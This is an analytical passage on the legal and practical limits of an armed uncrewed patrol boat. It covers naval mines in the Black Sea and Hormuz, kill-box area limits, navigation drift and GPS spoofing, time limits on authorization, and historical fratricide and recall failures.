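The US Navy's Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, as Nasu and Letts describe it, travels under its own power to a preset location and waits there for a specified surface target. Once it has settled, it stays in place like any bottom mine. But if it navigates badly, it settles in the wrong place and the minelayer's chart shows the wrong position.

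Newer programmes use uncrewed submarines to lay mines. In 2019 the US Navy gave Boeing a contract for four Orcas, large uncrewed submarines intended mainly for minelaying. It planned for them to carry Hammerhead, a mine that holds a torpedo, like its predecessor CAPTOR. In 2024 it hired General Dynamics to develop MEDUSA, a smaller, expendable vehicle that a crewed submarine would launch through a torpedo tube to lay mines covertly.

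Uncrewed submarines such as the Orca keep crews out of dangerous water, but they make it easier to lose the record of where mines were laid. If an Orca laid its mines while out of contact and sank on the way home, the Navy would know only where it had planned to put them, and would have to base any later warning to shipping on those planned positions.

### Mines adrift in the Black Sea

Drifting mines appeared in the Black Sea within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia said that about 420 Ukrainian mines had broken loose in storms. Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of setting captured mines adrift. On 26 March, Turkish divers defused one near the Bosphorus, roughly 600 kilometres from the Ukrainian port of Odesa, where Russia said the approaches had been mined.

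Some of the mines in the Black Sea were still live. In September 2022, one damaged a Romanian minesweeper that had gone out to destroy it. In December 2023, twenty-two months into the war, a Panama-flagged bulk carrier hit a mine on its way to load grain at a Danube port, injuring two people on board. The following month, Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria agreed to form a joint mine-clearing group.

It remains unclear how many of these mines broke loose and how many were released. The 1907 rules required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour, and anchored ones to become harmless as soon as their moorings broke. The convention did not formally apply to this war because Russia never joined it. Because the mines were drifting, nobody could warn ships about a fixed danger zone.

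Mines that stay on their moorings also outlast the wars they were laid for. Hague VIII requires states to do their utmost to remove their mines when a war ends. But in The Journal's *US says it's hunting for explosive mines*, Scott Savitz of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, says some areas remain uncleared from the Second World War and even the First because clearance takes time and resources.

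### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz after its war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, but estimates of how many vary widely. In March, The Maritime Executive's *Two Types of Iranian Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relayed a CBS report that US intelligence had found at least a dozen. In June, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated about 80. By late August, according to Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026), US officials said they had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane, but that only 11 were mines and "just a few" had been properly deployed.

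US officials had an interest in making the threat sound small, and some mines may have been outside the lane or drifted out of it. But even by their count of 11 mines, the work was slow. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, puts the clearance at four and a half months and China's stock at up to 100,000 mines. Clearance time would not rise in strict proportion to the number of mines, since much of it is spent searching. Still, a US force clearing mines in the western Pacific would probably face far more than 11, with the Chinese navy close by.

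Iran chose the minefield's location to steer traffic. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's top officer, said that Iran wanted to force ships over to its side of the strait (Bloomberg, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*, 2026). That works only if shipowners know roughly where the mines are, but Iran gained from their uncertainty about the exact positions. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a senior Iranian official's claim that only Tehran knew where all the mines were. Keeping that knowledge to itself is close to the reverse of the duty to notify in the 1907 convention, which Persia, as Iran then was, signed but never ratified.

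No public report describes a time limit on the Iranian mines. Iran promised to remove them under a summer agreement with Washington, but the agreement collapsed and the mines stayed, according to Axios' *Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Their target limits were also loose. The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes one type, the Maham 3, as a moored mine that senses nearby ships by magnetism and sound, both of which a tanker produces.

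Even so, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes by early September, according to Stephen N R. Iran has claimed several strikes, including two on tankers in late November, without independent confirmation. The mines may have done more harm through fear than explosions. War-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its pre-war price, though missile and drone attacks on ships account for part of the increase.

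On 27 August the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that his forces had cleared the recognized shipping lanes. The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Three days later, according to a US official, US forces struck two launchers on Larak Island that Iranian forces were preparing to fire mine-carrying rockets from into the strait (Ravid 2026, *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat*). On 3 September Iran said it had laid more mines overnight (Güngör 2026, *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz*). On 29 November a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before it could lay any mines (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*). The US military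 says the main routes remain clear.

### Mine, torpedo or warship?

If an armed uncrewed vessel were legally a mine, its owner would have to warn shipping about it, and if it were a torpedo, it would have to become harmless after missing its target. Nasu and Letts consider both possibilities and a third, that it is a warship. They think the answer depends on how states classify such vessels and whether other states agree, so they don't argue for any of the three.

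The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries its national markings, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. On a plain reading, this excludes a boat with nobody on board. But the definition goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, and Nasu and Letts find no evidence that its drafters meant to exclude uncrewed vessels, which they had no reason to consider.

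A warship may pass through foreign territorial seas and, in wartime, may launch attacks, stop and search merchant ships, and enforce blockades. A mine or torpedo has no right of passage, and its presence in another state's territorial sea without consent violates that state's sovereignty. States that want to send armed boats past other countries' coasts therefore have a reason to call them warships, and the coastal states have a reason to reject that label.

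Nasu and Letts expect a vessel's intended use to decide whether it counts as a torpedo. A vessel built for a single attack seems to count, but one that returns home and sails again does not. It is hard to decide when a weapon that can turn around and search again has missed. If a torpedo-like weapon passes behind a destroyer and circles back, its owner could say that the attack is still under way. Without a time limit, the owner could keep saying so until the battery runs out.

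The legal definition of a mine has also widened since 1907. The *San Remo Manual*, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare, defines a mine as any explosive device laid in the water, on the seabed or beneath it to damage or sink ships or keep them out of an area. Nasu and Letts are unsure whether this includes a vessel with explosives built into it. An uncrewed submarine that sits on the seabed for a week and then rams a passing ship comes close to meeting the definition.

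The patrol boat carries missiles and is meant to return, so it is neither a torpedo nor a mine in the ordinary sense. If it isn't a warship either, then according to Nasu and Letts, a navy can legitimately use it outside self-defence only when a warship has launched it and keeps sufficient control over it. A boat sent from shore would fail that test, and one sent from a frigate might fail it when the link dropped, so communications denial could be a legal problem as well as a practical one. No treaty settles whether limits set before launch would count as sufficient control.

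### What changes when the weapon can move

Unlike a mine, the patrol boat can go looking for ships. The mine in the earlier example endangers ships that pass within 30 metres, so it threatens a strip of water 60 metres wide. A boat that can fire from 30 kilometres threatens a strip 60 kilometres wide even when stationary. If traffic is spread evenly, a thousand times as many ships pass within the boat's reach, and each is another chance for the target-class test to fail.

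Warnings are also harder to give for an autonomous boat than for a minefield. A navy can mark a minefield on a chart so that merchant ships can go around it. It could also publish the boat's patrol area, but that area might cover thousands of square kilometres of busy sea, and publishing it would help the enemy find the boat.

In other respects, the boat is easier to limit than a mine. It can compare radar, camera and radio signals and look again before firing, while most mines have only the few seconds in which a ship passes overhead. If its software and engine work, the boat can also leave when its time is up, so nobody has to spend months searching the seabed for it. A boat that breaks down can drift like a loose mine.

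The patrol boat also has no anchor, so it stays inside its area limit only while it can determine its position correctly, and an enemy can interfere with that from a distance. A mine on a sound mooring stays inside its limit even if all its electronics fail.

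## Limiting the area

The kill box is the obvious model for the patrol boat's area limit. US forces developed it for aircraft and artillery attacking targets on land, where a boundary can follow a river and many targets don't move.

### The kill box in US doctrine

Planners in South Korea and West Germany created the first kill boxes in the late 1970s by dividing the map into a grid, so that they could quickly coordinate attacks by aircraft and artillery. Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*, recount how US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq then used "killboxes" mainly as map squares for navigation and for keeping aircraft apart. The services began making the kill box a formal measure in 2005. Since 2009 they have based kill boxes on a worldwide grid of cells measuring half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. At 20 degrees north, a cell is 30 nautical miles (56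 kilometres) tall and about 28 wide. Four cells make a box roughly 60 nautical miles square, a plausible size for the boat's patrol.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the commander whom other forces are supporting in an area is responsible for setting up a kill box there and must first consult the other commanders it affects. While the box is open, forces may attack surface targets inside it without checking with that commander each time, and pilots don't need a controller to clear each weapon release. Aircraft and troops with no part in the attack must stay out.

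These rules mainly protect a force from its own weapons. They do little to protect civilians, who depend on the crews to identify each target and obey the law of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in bold type that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". A pilot can act on that warning by looking again at a doubtful target, but the patrol boat has only the target-class test to guard against indiscriminate fire.

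A kill box opens at a published time for a published duration, and headquarters announces any change by voice and data links. Fillman and DeFore wanted every kill box to appear on the airspace control order, which sets out for all forces how commanders have divided the airspace, because otherwise some units would not know that the box existed. In the opening phase of past wars, headquarters updated that order up to 12 times a day. A joint test in 2021 confirmed that staff still had to track by hand which boxes were open. Researchers preparing for the test found that the 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions that the planning software could not carry out, because its message format, which dated from 2004, had no code for a kill box. The services restrict distribution of the current manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment*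 (2022), so outsiders can't check how it handles a weapon that has lost contact.

At 12 updates a day, the boat would miss about 31 in its sixty-three hours without a link. If its commander announced during that time that the box had closed, every other ship and aircraft in the force might hear, but the boat would not. The rest of the force would therefore have to treat the box as open until the boat's authority ran out, and a frigate that the commander wanted to send through on the second day would have to go around.

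### How large the box must be

On land, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer to place many boundaries along recognizable terrain. They note that maritime areas normally don't use the fire support coordination line, one of the main boundaries in land operations. Open water has no terrain to mark a boundary, so a captain can cross the edge of a kill box without seeing any sign of it. The target can also leave the box, and neutral vessels can enter it.

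Suppose a satellite photographs a Chinese destroyer and the commander wants a box that is sure to contain it when the boat arrives. If the destroyer can travel at speed *v* and *t* hours have passed, it may have gone up to *vt* miles in any direction. It is therefore somewhere in a circle with that radius:

*Search area = π × (v × t)²*

At 20 knots, the circle covers about 1,260 square nautical miles after one hour and 45,000 after six. Its area grows with the square of both time and speed, so doubling the delay quadruples it, and a destroyer that could keep up 30 knots would have a circle two and a quarter times as large.

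The destroyer can keep moving from the time the satellite photographs it until the weapon arrives. If staff need two hours to process the picture and approve the mission, and the boat needs four hours to get there, the destroyer has six hours to move. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover 200 miles in about 25 minutes, during which the destroyer could move only 8 miles. Fast weapons therefore need much smaller boxes than slow ones, given equally fresh information.

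A box 60 miles square, centred on the photographed position, is certain to contain the destroyer for only an hour and a half. After six hours, it covers 8% of the circle the destroyer could have reached. The commander can enlarge the box, but then the boat has more water to search and more neutral vessels to avoid.

If staff could be sure that the destroyer had stayed within 30 degrees either side of its original heading, the six-hour search area would shrink to a sixth of its size, or about 7,500 square miles. But a captain who suspects that a satellite has passed overhead has good reason to change course.

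The commander could also make the box move along the destroyer's expected track. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), a study of geofencing for road vehicles, mentions allowed areas that travel with a convoy. A boat without a link would have to follow a schedule loaded before launch. If the destroyer turned back, the box would keep moving along the expected track and might pass over other ships.

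The formula applies when a commander is pursuing a ship that someone has already seen. For an ambush, the commander puts a fixed box across a route that enemy ships are likely to use and waits. The box needs to be only wide enough to cover the route and long enough for the boat to detect and attack a ship before the ship leaves it. A ship at 20 knots takes three hours to cross 60 nautical miles. The box doesn't have to grow as the patrol goes on, which makes an ambush much easier to limit by area than a pursuit. But an ambush works only where geography or habit makes the enemy's route predictable, and merchant ships often use the same routes.

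### The part of the box that is certain

A weapon can keep to a boundary only as accurately as it can measure its own position. Satellite navigation, using GPS or its Chinese counterpart BeiDou, locates the boat to within a few metres. Without it, the boat has to rely on inertial navigation, which estimates position from onboard motion sensors. Small sensor errors accumulate, so the estimate gets worse with time.

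Take an error that grows by one nautical mile an hour. After six hours, the boat could be six miles from its estimated position in any direction. Its software can be certain that a place is inside the box only if that place appears to be at least six miles from every edge. In a box 60 miles square, this leaves a smaller square with sides of 48 miles, or 64% of the original area. In general:

*Part certain to be inside = ((60 − 2t) ÷ 60)²*

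| Hours | Search area for a 20-knot ship since its last sighting (square nautical miles) | Part of a 60-mile-square box certain to be inside since the last reliable fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 93% |
| 3 | 11,300 | 81% |
| 6 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 12 | 181,000 | 36% |
| 24 | 724,000 | 4% |

After 30 hours without satellite navigation, the boat cannot be certain of any part of its box. If it lost satellite navigation and its link at hour nine, it would be unable to attack after hour 39, for the last 33 hours of its patrol. With a smaller box, 20 miles square, it would lose that certainty after ten hours.

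Even these figures are optimistic, because manufacturers often quote inertial drift as a median, which the real error exceeds half the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin would have to be about twice as wide for 95% confidence. Then 34% of the 60-mile box would be usable after six hours, and none of it after about fourteen.

Areas where attacks are forbidden need margins too. Suppose the commander excludes a shipping lane 10 miles wide that runs straight across the box. The boat starts with 83% of the box available. Six hours after its last fix, it has to stay six miles from both sides of the lane and from the outer edges of the box, which leaves only 35%.

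The area test applies to the target's position rather than the boat's, and locating the target adds further errors. If the boat's compass is off by one degree, a ship 30 kilometres away appears about half a kilometre from its true position. A ship travelling at 20 knots also moves 1.2 kilometres in the two minutes a missile takes to fly 30 kilometres, so it may leave the box after the boat fires. These errors are minor compared with six miles of drift, but they remain even when satellite navigation is working perfectly.

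### Other ways to fix a position

The boat doesn't need continuous position fixes, because any reliable fix resets the drift. Suppose a camera that tracks stars gives a position accurate to one mile every 12 hours. The usable share of the 60-mile box then falls from 93% just after a fix to 32% just before the next. If cloud blocks one fix, the boat goes 24 hours between fixes, and the usable share falls below 3%.

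Near land, the boat can measure its distance from headlands by radar or match the depth of the seabed to a chart. Neither works well in the middle of the Philippine Sea, where land is often hundreds of miles away and the seabed several kilometres down. *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, published in *The Maritime Executive*, proposes finding the boat's position from signals that already exist for other purposes. Mobile-phone masts could provide such signals, but only near a coast. Communications satellites cover the open ocean, but an enemy already jamming the boat's satellite link may be blocking the same signals.

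Better antennas can also keep satellite navigation working for longer. In October 2026 the Dutch survey company Fugro was fitting its ships with antennas and software that filter out jamming, after interference in the Gulf had stopped some of the ships from working. Its chief executive, Mark Heine, told Reuters that the equipment "makes a difference already", according to MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026). This is encouraging because survey ships need very precise positions, but Heine didn't say how much jamming the new antennas can withstand. The jamming in the Gulf also may not have been aimed at Fugro's ships in particular, whereas Chinese jamming would be aimed at stopping an armed boat.

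### Interference at sea in 2025 and 2026

Jamming leaves a satellite receiver without a position, while spoofing gives it a false one. Jamming is the safer failure because the boat's software can respond to the missing position by widening the margin or holding fire. A spoofed position looks normal, so the area test can pass even when the target is far outside the permitted area.

Merchant ships already encounter spoofing in many seas. Large ships must carry AIS, a radio system that broadcasts their identity and position, with the position normally taken from the ship's GPS receiver. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for ships that appeared to jump more than five kilometres off their predicted track, move faster than 60 knots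 or sail over land. They then checked whether nearby ships did the same, because a spoofing transmitter, unlike a faulty receiver, affects many ships.

Raymaker and colleagues counted 17,936 such episodes on 2,663 ships and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Six hotspots were in East Asian seas and five on Chinese inland rivers. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less, a period in which inertial navigation would drift by well under a mile, but 68 lasted more than a day. They found the pattern in a Red Sea hotspot four months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there in May 2025 after a spoofing incident.

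The true number of episodes is higher, because the method leaves out displacements of less than five kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on single ships. But merchant ships use open civilian signals that are fairly easy to forge. A US Navy boat would presumably use encrypted military signals, which are much harder to forge, though an enemy can still jam them. The count is therefore a better measure of how common interference has become than of how often someone could mislead a naval weapon.

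The war with Iran made interference in the Gulf much worse in 2026. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that in November jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. That number must include many ships at anchor or elsewhere in the region, since far fewer were passing through the strait. The intensity has also varied. In early August, reports of interference were below their March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships. The overview treated missiles and drones as the greater concern.

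Interference also occurs far from any fighting. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on the night of 29 January involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach. *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (Yachting Monthly, 2026) reports that the British government advised the maritime sector in October to plan for disruption and practise using alternatives.

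A boat can detect crude spoofing by comparing the satellite position with its inertial estimate. If the two suddenly differ by 20 miles, the software should reject the satellite position. A patient enemy could move the false position by slightly less than a mile an hour, which looks the same as ordinary inertial drift. After 12 hours the boat could be nearly 12 miles from where its software places it, and the software would have added no extra margin because it would still treat the satellite position as accurate to a few metres. To prevent this, the boat would have to keep widening its margin, even when the satellite signals seemed good, until a separate source such as the stars confirmed its position.

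### What a geofence guarantees

Engineers can prove that a vehicle will stay inside a boundary, provided that certain assumptions hold. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this for an F-16 fighter modified for research. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a standard escape manoeuvre at that moment, a level turn of 180 degrees. From the prediction it calculates how much room would be left before the boundary, and it uses the answer to blend the pilot's command with the escape turn:

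*Command to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape turn*

Far from the boundary, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft runs out of room, λ rises to 1 and the software takes over completely. Mathematically, if the escape turn works from the aircraft's starting position, it will work from every position the aircraft later reaches, whatever the pilot does.

In September 2024 the team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California, with pilots trying to break the limits. The software passed all 14 tests, which covered altitude, g-forces and geographic boundaries. In a g-force test, the measured load still went slightly over the limit because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands.

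The proof uses a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. It also assumes that the escape turn works as planned and that the software has the aircraft's correct position. For the patrol boat, the sea current matters in the way wind does for the aircraft. East of Taiwan, the Kuroshio current flows north at two knots or more, so a boat whose engine failed in the middle of a 60-mile-square box could drift out of it in about 15 hours. No steering software could prevent that, but a separate rule could lock the weapons when the engine failed.

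Yu and Scheidegger list drifting position estimates, out-of-date maps and falsified satellite navigation among the reasons vehicles break geofences. Their software, which they tested on simulated cars, uses the vehicle's position to calculate its distance from the boundary, and brakes or steers when the vehicle is about to cross. If the position were false, the software would miscalculate the distance and enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

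A fast boat can turn around within a few hundred metres, while six hours of inertial drift amounts to 11 kilometres. The research deals with steering, so it removes the smaller of these two errors. It also keeps only the boat inside the boundary, not a missile the boat has already launched. A missile that misses its target and continues searching needs its own boundary, and a way to destroy itself or dive into the sea on reaching it.

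### Three accidents with people in control

Area limits have also failed when people were navigating and making the decisions. On 10 September 1939, a week after Britain entered the Second World War, the British submarines HMS *Oxley* and HMS *Triton* were patrolling neighbouring sectors off Norway. That night *Triton*'s crew saw a submarine on the surface, challenged it several times by signal lamp and received no answer that they recognized. *Triton* fired two torpedoes and sank *Oxley*, leaving only two survivors. An inquiry found that *Oxley* had been out of position, inside *Triton*'s sector.

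Patrol boats in neighbouring boxes could repeat that accident. If each boat's position error grows by a mile an hour and its software adds no margin, the boxes must be 12 miles apart to ensure that the boats stay apart for six hours, not counting the range of their missiles. *Triton*'s crew at least had a chance to identify the other submarine, and they tried more than once.

In October 1944 the US submarine *Seawolf* disappeared near the island of Morotai, in what is now Indonesia, with about 100 people on board. A US destroyer escort, the *Richard M. Rowell*, probably sank it. *Rowell* was hunting a Japanese submarine that had just torpedoed another American ship, and detected a submarine in a lane where US forces were not supposed to attack submarines. *Seawolf* was running a day late, and *Rowell*'s captain believed no American submarine was nearby. The crew heard sonar signals from the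 target but took them for attempted jamming, and *Rowell* attacked.

Software that strictly enforced the lane would have done better than the captain, provided it had the right position, because it would have held fire whatever anyone believed about the submarine. This is an advantage of a fixed area limit, but the limit would also have protected a Japanese submarine in the lane, which is presumably why the captain was willing to ignore the rule.

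The third accident happened in peacetime, to a civilian ship. In December 1988 a US Navy fighter launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile during an exercise at a test range near Kauai, Hawaii. The Navy had published a warning to shipping, but the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* had left port before receiving it and sailed into the range. The Harpoon's seeker locked on to *Jagvivek* instead of the intended target. The missile carried a dummy warhead, but the impact killed a sailor.

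Here the missile was inside the correct area and nobody had made a navigation error. The area limit failed to protect *Jagvivek* because it depended on there being no other ships in the area. The range was in familiar waters, and the Navy could have checked for traffic shortly before firing. A commander who sends a boat into a declared zone in wartime has to assume that some ships will miss the warning, whatever the zone's legal status.

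### The Taiwan Strait and the Philippine Sea

The number of ships at risk in a box depends on where the commander puts it. Nearly half of the world's container ships passed through the Taiwan Strait in the first seven months of 2022, according to ship-tracking data compiled by Bloomberg. The strait is about 70 miles wide at its narrowest, so a 60-mile-square box there would span most of its width and leave merchant ships little room to go around. A box of the same size would take up about a quarter of one percent of the Philippine Sea, which covers more than five million square kilometres.

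If 240 ships a day sail through the strait at 12 knots, ten enter every hour and each takes five hours to travel 60 miles, so about 50 are in any 60-mile stretch at a given moment, not counting fishing boats. If ten ships a day cross a box of the same length in the open Philippine Sea at that speed, about two are inside it at a time. These are illustrative round numbers, not counts, and ships also enter and leave the box during a patrol.

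If a destroyer is last seen in the middle of a strait 100 miles wide, the coasts reduce the six-hour search area from 45,000 square miles to 23,000. At the traffic densities above, that smaller area would still contain about 190 merchant ships, compared with 26 in the full circle in the Philippine Sea. The boat could fix its position more easily in the strait, with land on both sides, but a small navigation error would matter more there because of the heavier traffic.

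So if a commander has a choice, the open sea is the better place for a weapon without a link. The commander may not have one, because an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan would have to cross the strait. Peacetime traffic data can also make an area look emptier than it would be in a war. Many ships near Hormuz now turn off AIS to avoid attack. According to JMIC (2026), the multinational naval information centre for the region, independent tracking data in late September 2026 showed fewer than ten ships a day passing through in each direction, while US Navy data showed about 30 in total. A commander who relied on the tracking data could have missed a third or more of the traffic, and perhaps most of it.

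Other ships broadcast false positions. MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) noted that in September a Chinese research vessel stayed for days in the Bashi Channel, which links the Philippine Sea to the South China Sea, while its AIS signal placed it somewhere else. A commander checking a proposed box there on a traffic map would not have seen the vessel.

War would also change where merchant ships sail. When China held missile drills around Taiwan in August 2022, some merchant ships avoided the strait and sailed east of the island. In a longer conflict, many more would probably take that route, which runs through the western Philippine Sea. The commander might have chosen a patrol area there because peacetime maps showed few ships.

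## Limiting the time

A commander's picture of the shipping in a patrol area goes out of date within hours, while an armed uncrewed boat can stay at sea for days. Suppose the patrol boat in the Philippine Sea carries fuel for five days and has permission to attack for three. Two other periods also matter, and people often confuse all four:

| Clock | What it measures | What determines it | The patrol boat |
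|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | How long the boat can keep running | Fuel or battery | Five days |
| Permission | How long it may attack | The commander | Three days |
| Information | How long the commander's knowledge of the area stays good enough to act on | Ships' speeds, the enemy, politics | About three hours for merchant traffic |
| Harmlessness | How long before it must stop being a danger to anyone | Its fuzes, and whether it returns, sinks or explodes | Four days, to allow for the trip home |

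The time limit in the authorization limits only how long the boat may choose targets. When it expires, the boat stops choosing them, but it still has missiles on deck and may still run into a ferry. The one-hour rule for drifting mines in Hague Convention VIII limits how long the weapon remains dangerous, because it requires the mine to become harmless.

The boat can tell when its permission expires much more easily than it can tell where it is. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a few seconds in three days, whereas inertial navigation can drift by miles in a few hours. Jamming can't stop the clock either. The main risk is that the boat resets its clock from satellite signals, which provide the time as well as the position. An enemy who falsified them could end the boat's permission early, or extend it in the hope that the boat makes an embarrassing mistake. The software should therefore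 reject any correction larger than a few seconds.

### How long weapons can last

Published endurance figures range from minutes to months. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, says its Switchblade 600 loitering munition can fly for a little over 40 minutes, compared with nine hours for the Harpy. Ukraine's Magura V5 drone boat has a published endurance of 60 hours and a range of about 450 nautical miles. It would cover that distance in about 20 hours at its cruising speed of 22 knots, so the 60 hours must include a lot of waiting or slow running. Anduril says its Dive-LD uncrewed submarine can operate for ten days. Boeing's Orca, also an uncrewed submarine, has a range of about 6,500 nautical miles, which it would take three months to cover at three knots.

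If a commander sent an armed Orca to sea with no time limit, only its endurance would limit how long it could attack, and the commander would in effect have approved attacks for three months. Endurance is also a poor limit because it varies. A boat that waits with its engine off can stay at sea days longer than planned.

The Pentagon once rejected a weapon partly because it might search for too long. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any missile launcher that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially if the search area or mission time grew. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given an enemy new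 weaknesses to exploit, so the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. Work, who was later the US deputy secretary of defense, gives this account even though he generally defends autonomous weapons. The patrol boat's 60-mile-square box is more than 70 times the size of the area LOCAAS could search.

### How fast the shipping changes

Before signing the authorization, the commander looks at a map of every ship in the box. How long the map stays useful depends on how long ships stay. If ships cross a square of side *L* in straight lines from all directions, their average path inside it is π times the area divided by the perimeter, or π*L*/4. Dividing by their speed *v* gives the average time they spend in the box:

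*Average stay = πL ÷ 4v*

A ship crossing a box 60 nautical miles square travels 47 miles on average, which is less than the length of a side because many ships only cut across a corner. At 15 knots, the average crossing takes about three hours and eight minutes. The ships in the box are therefore replaced about 23 times during a three-day patrol, even if their number hardly changes from day to day.

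| Hours since the commander saw the map | Ships on the map that are still in the box | Share of all ships in the box during that time that were on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% |
| 6 | None | 34% |
| 24 | None | 12% |
| 72 | None | 4% |

Even a ship that sails along the diagonal leaves after five hours and forty minutes. By the end of the patrol, 96% of the ships that have been in the boat's area are ones nobody assessed when the commander signed. These figures assume steady traffic at a constant speed. Fishing boats may work in one place all day, and ships following a lane straight across the area take four hours.

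The commander could also check ships outside the box that might enter it later. To cover six hours, staff would have to search 90 miles beyond every edge, an area about 14 times as large as the box. Covering three days would mean searching more than a thousand miles out. Merchant ships often declare their destinations, which helps, but captains change their plans when a war begins.

A commander's estimate of the danger to civilians can stay valid longer than a list of the ships in the box, provided that the pattern of traffic holds. If the box usually contains two merchant ships and no ferries, that may still be true on the third day, when every individual ship is different. The known position of an enemy destroyer goes out of date much faster, because the area in which it could be grows with the square of the elapsed time. The knowledge that the two countries are at war may stay correct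 for months and then become false in a minute.

### The gap between decision and effect

Some philosophers think a person's control over a weapon weakens as the time between the decision and its effect grows. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots without considering the wind. But once the arrow is in the air, the wind can blow even the expert's shot off course. Control therefore depends on how long the effect takes to arrive and on what could change in the meantime.

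Devitt also gives the usual reply, that weapons used at a distance have always involved such a gap. If a civilian walks into the target area after launch, people have generally considered the death terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired acted on the best knowledge available. A cruise missile flying 1,500 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour takes an hour and forty minutes, by which time nearly half the merchant ships in a 60-mile box would have left. Anyone who accepts long missile flights at sea can't object to the patrol boat just because its information is out of date when it attacks.

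Work goes further and argues that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough. The weapon may then finish the sequence alone, provided it stays within authorized limits, including time limits. One of Work's examples is a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. They strike within seconds, and it would be absurd to require 40 people to supervise them. But Work also wants whoever authorizes an attack to know enough about the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. That information hardly changes in a few seconds, but the shipping in the patrol boat's box changes about 20 times during sixty-three hours without a link, so relying on the initial decision begins to conflict with the need for that information.

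The reply from history also relies on treating the harm as bad luck. Devitt describes the harm in such cases as the result of an uncertainty that nobody foresaw. But a commander who authorizes a three-day search can foresee that nearly all the ships the boat meets will be new arrivals, so if the boat sinks one by mistake, the commander can't say that its arrival was a surprise.

Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that to know something, a person must hold a belief they would give up if it were false. Suppose the boat was the commander's only sensor in the area. At hour 50, the commander believes that there are no ferries in the box, but would believe this even if there were three. The commander therefore no longer knows this, and if the belief is true, it is true by luck. The boat is in a better position because it can check each ship before firing, which many long-range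 missiles can't do. Devitt thinks it would be just for a weapon to call off its attack if a child walked into the target building. But the boat can respond only to what its sensors can measure, and no camera or radar on board can detect a ceasefire.

The length of the gap matters less than how much can change during it. A gap of an hour and forty minutes matters more for a missile aimed at a moving ship than for one aimed at a bridge, because the ship can travel a long way in that time.

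### The order that missed the submarines

Weapons can be hard to recall even with trained crews on board. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler, broadcast an order to all German submarines to stop fighting and return to base. There were 45 in the Atlantic. Many did not receive the order, some crews disregarded it, and only eight boats obeyed at once, according to the British official history, which Hoheisel-Huxmann (2000) quotes in *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511*.

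One submarine still at sea was U-2336, a small coastal boat under Emil Klusmeier, which had left Norway on 1 May. At about 11 p.m. on 7 May, some 80 hours after the broadcast, it attacked a convoy off the Isle of May in Scotland. Within minutes it sank two merchant ships, the *Avondale Park* and the Norwegian *Sneland I*, killing nine people. The ships were the last Allied merchant vessels that a German submarine sank in the war.

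Klusmeier later said that the order never reached the boat. The Scottish Shipwrecks web page *Avondale Park* leaves open whether that was true or whether he ignored the order because this was his first and last chance of success. It dates the ceasefire to midnight on 7 May, which might put the attack an hour before the deadline. However, the official history describes an order to stop fighting that eight boats obeyed at once, which suggests that it took effect immediately. Germany's formal surrender took effect late on 8 May, so the sinkings came after the order but before the end of the war.

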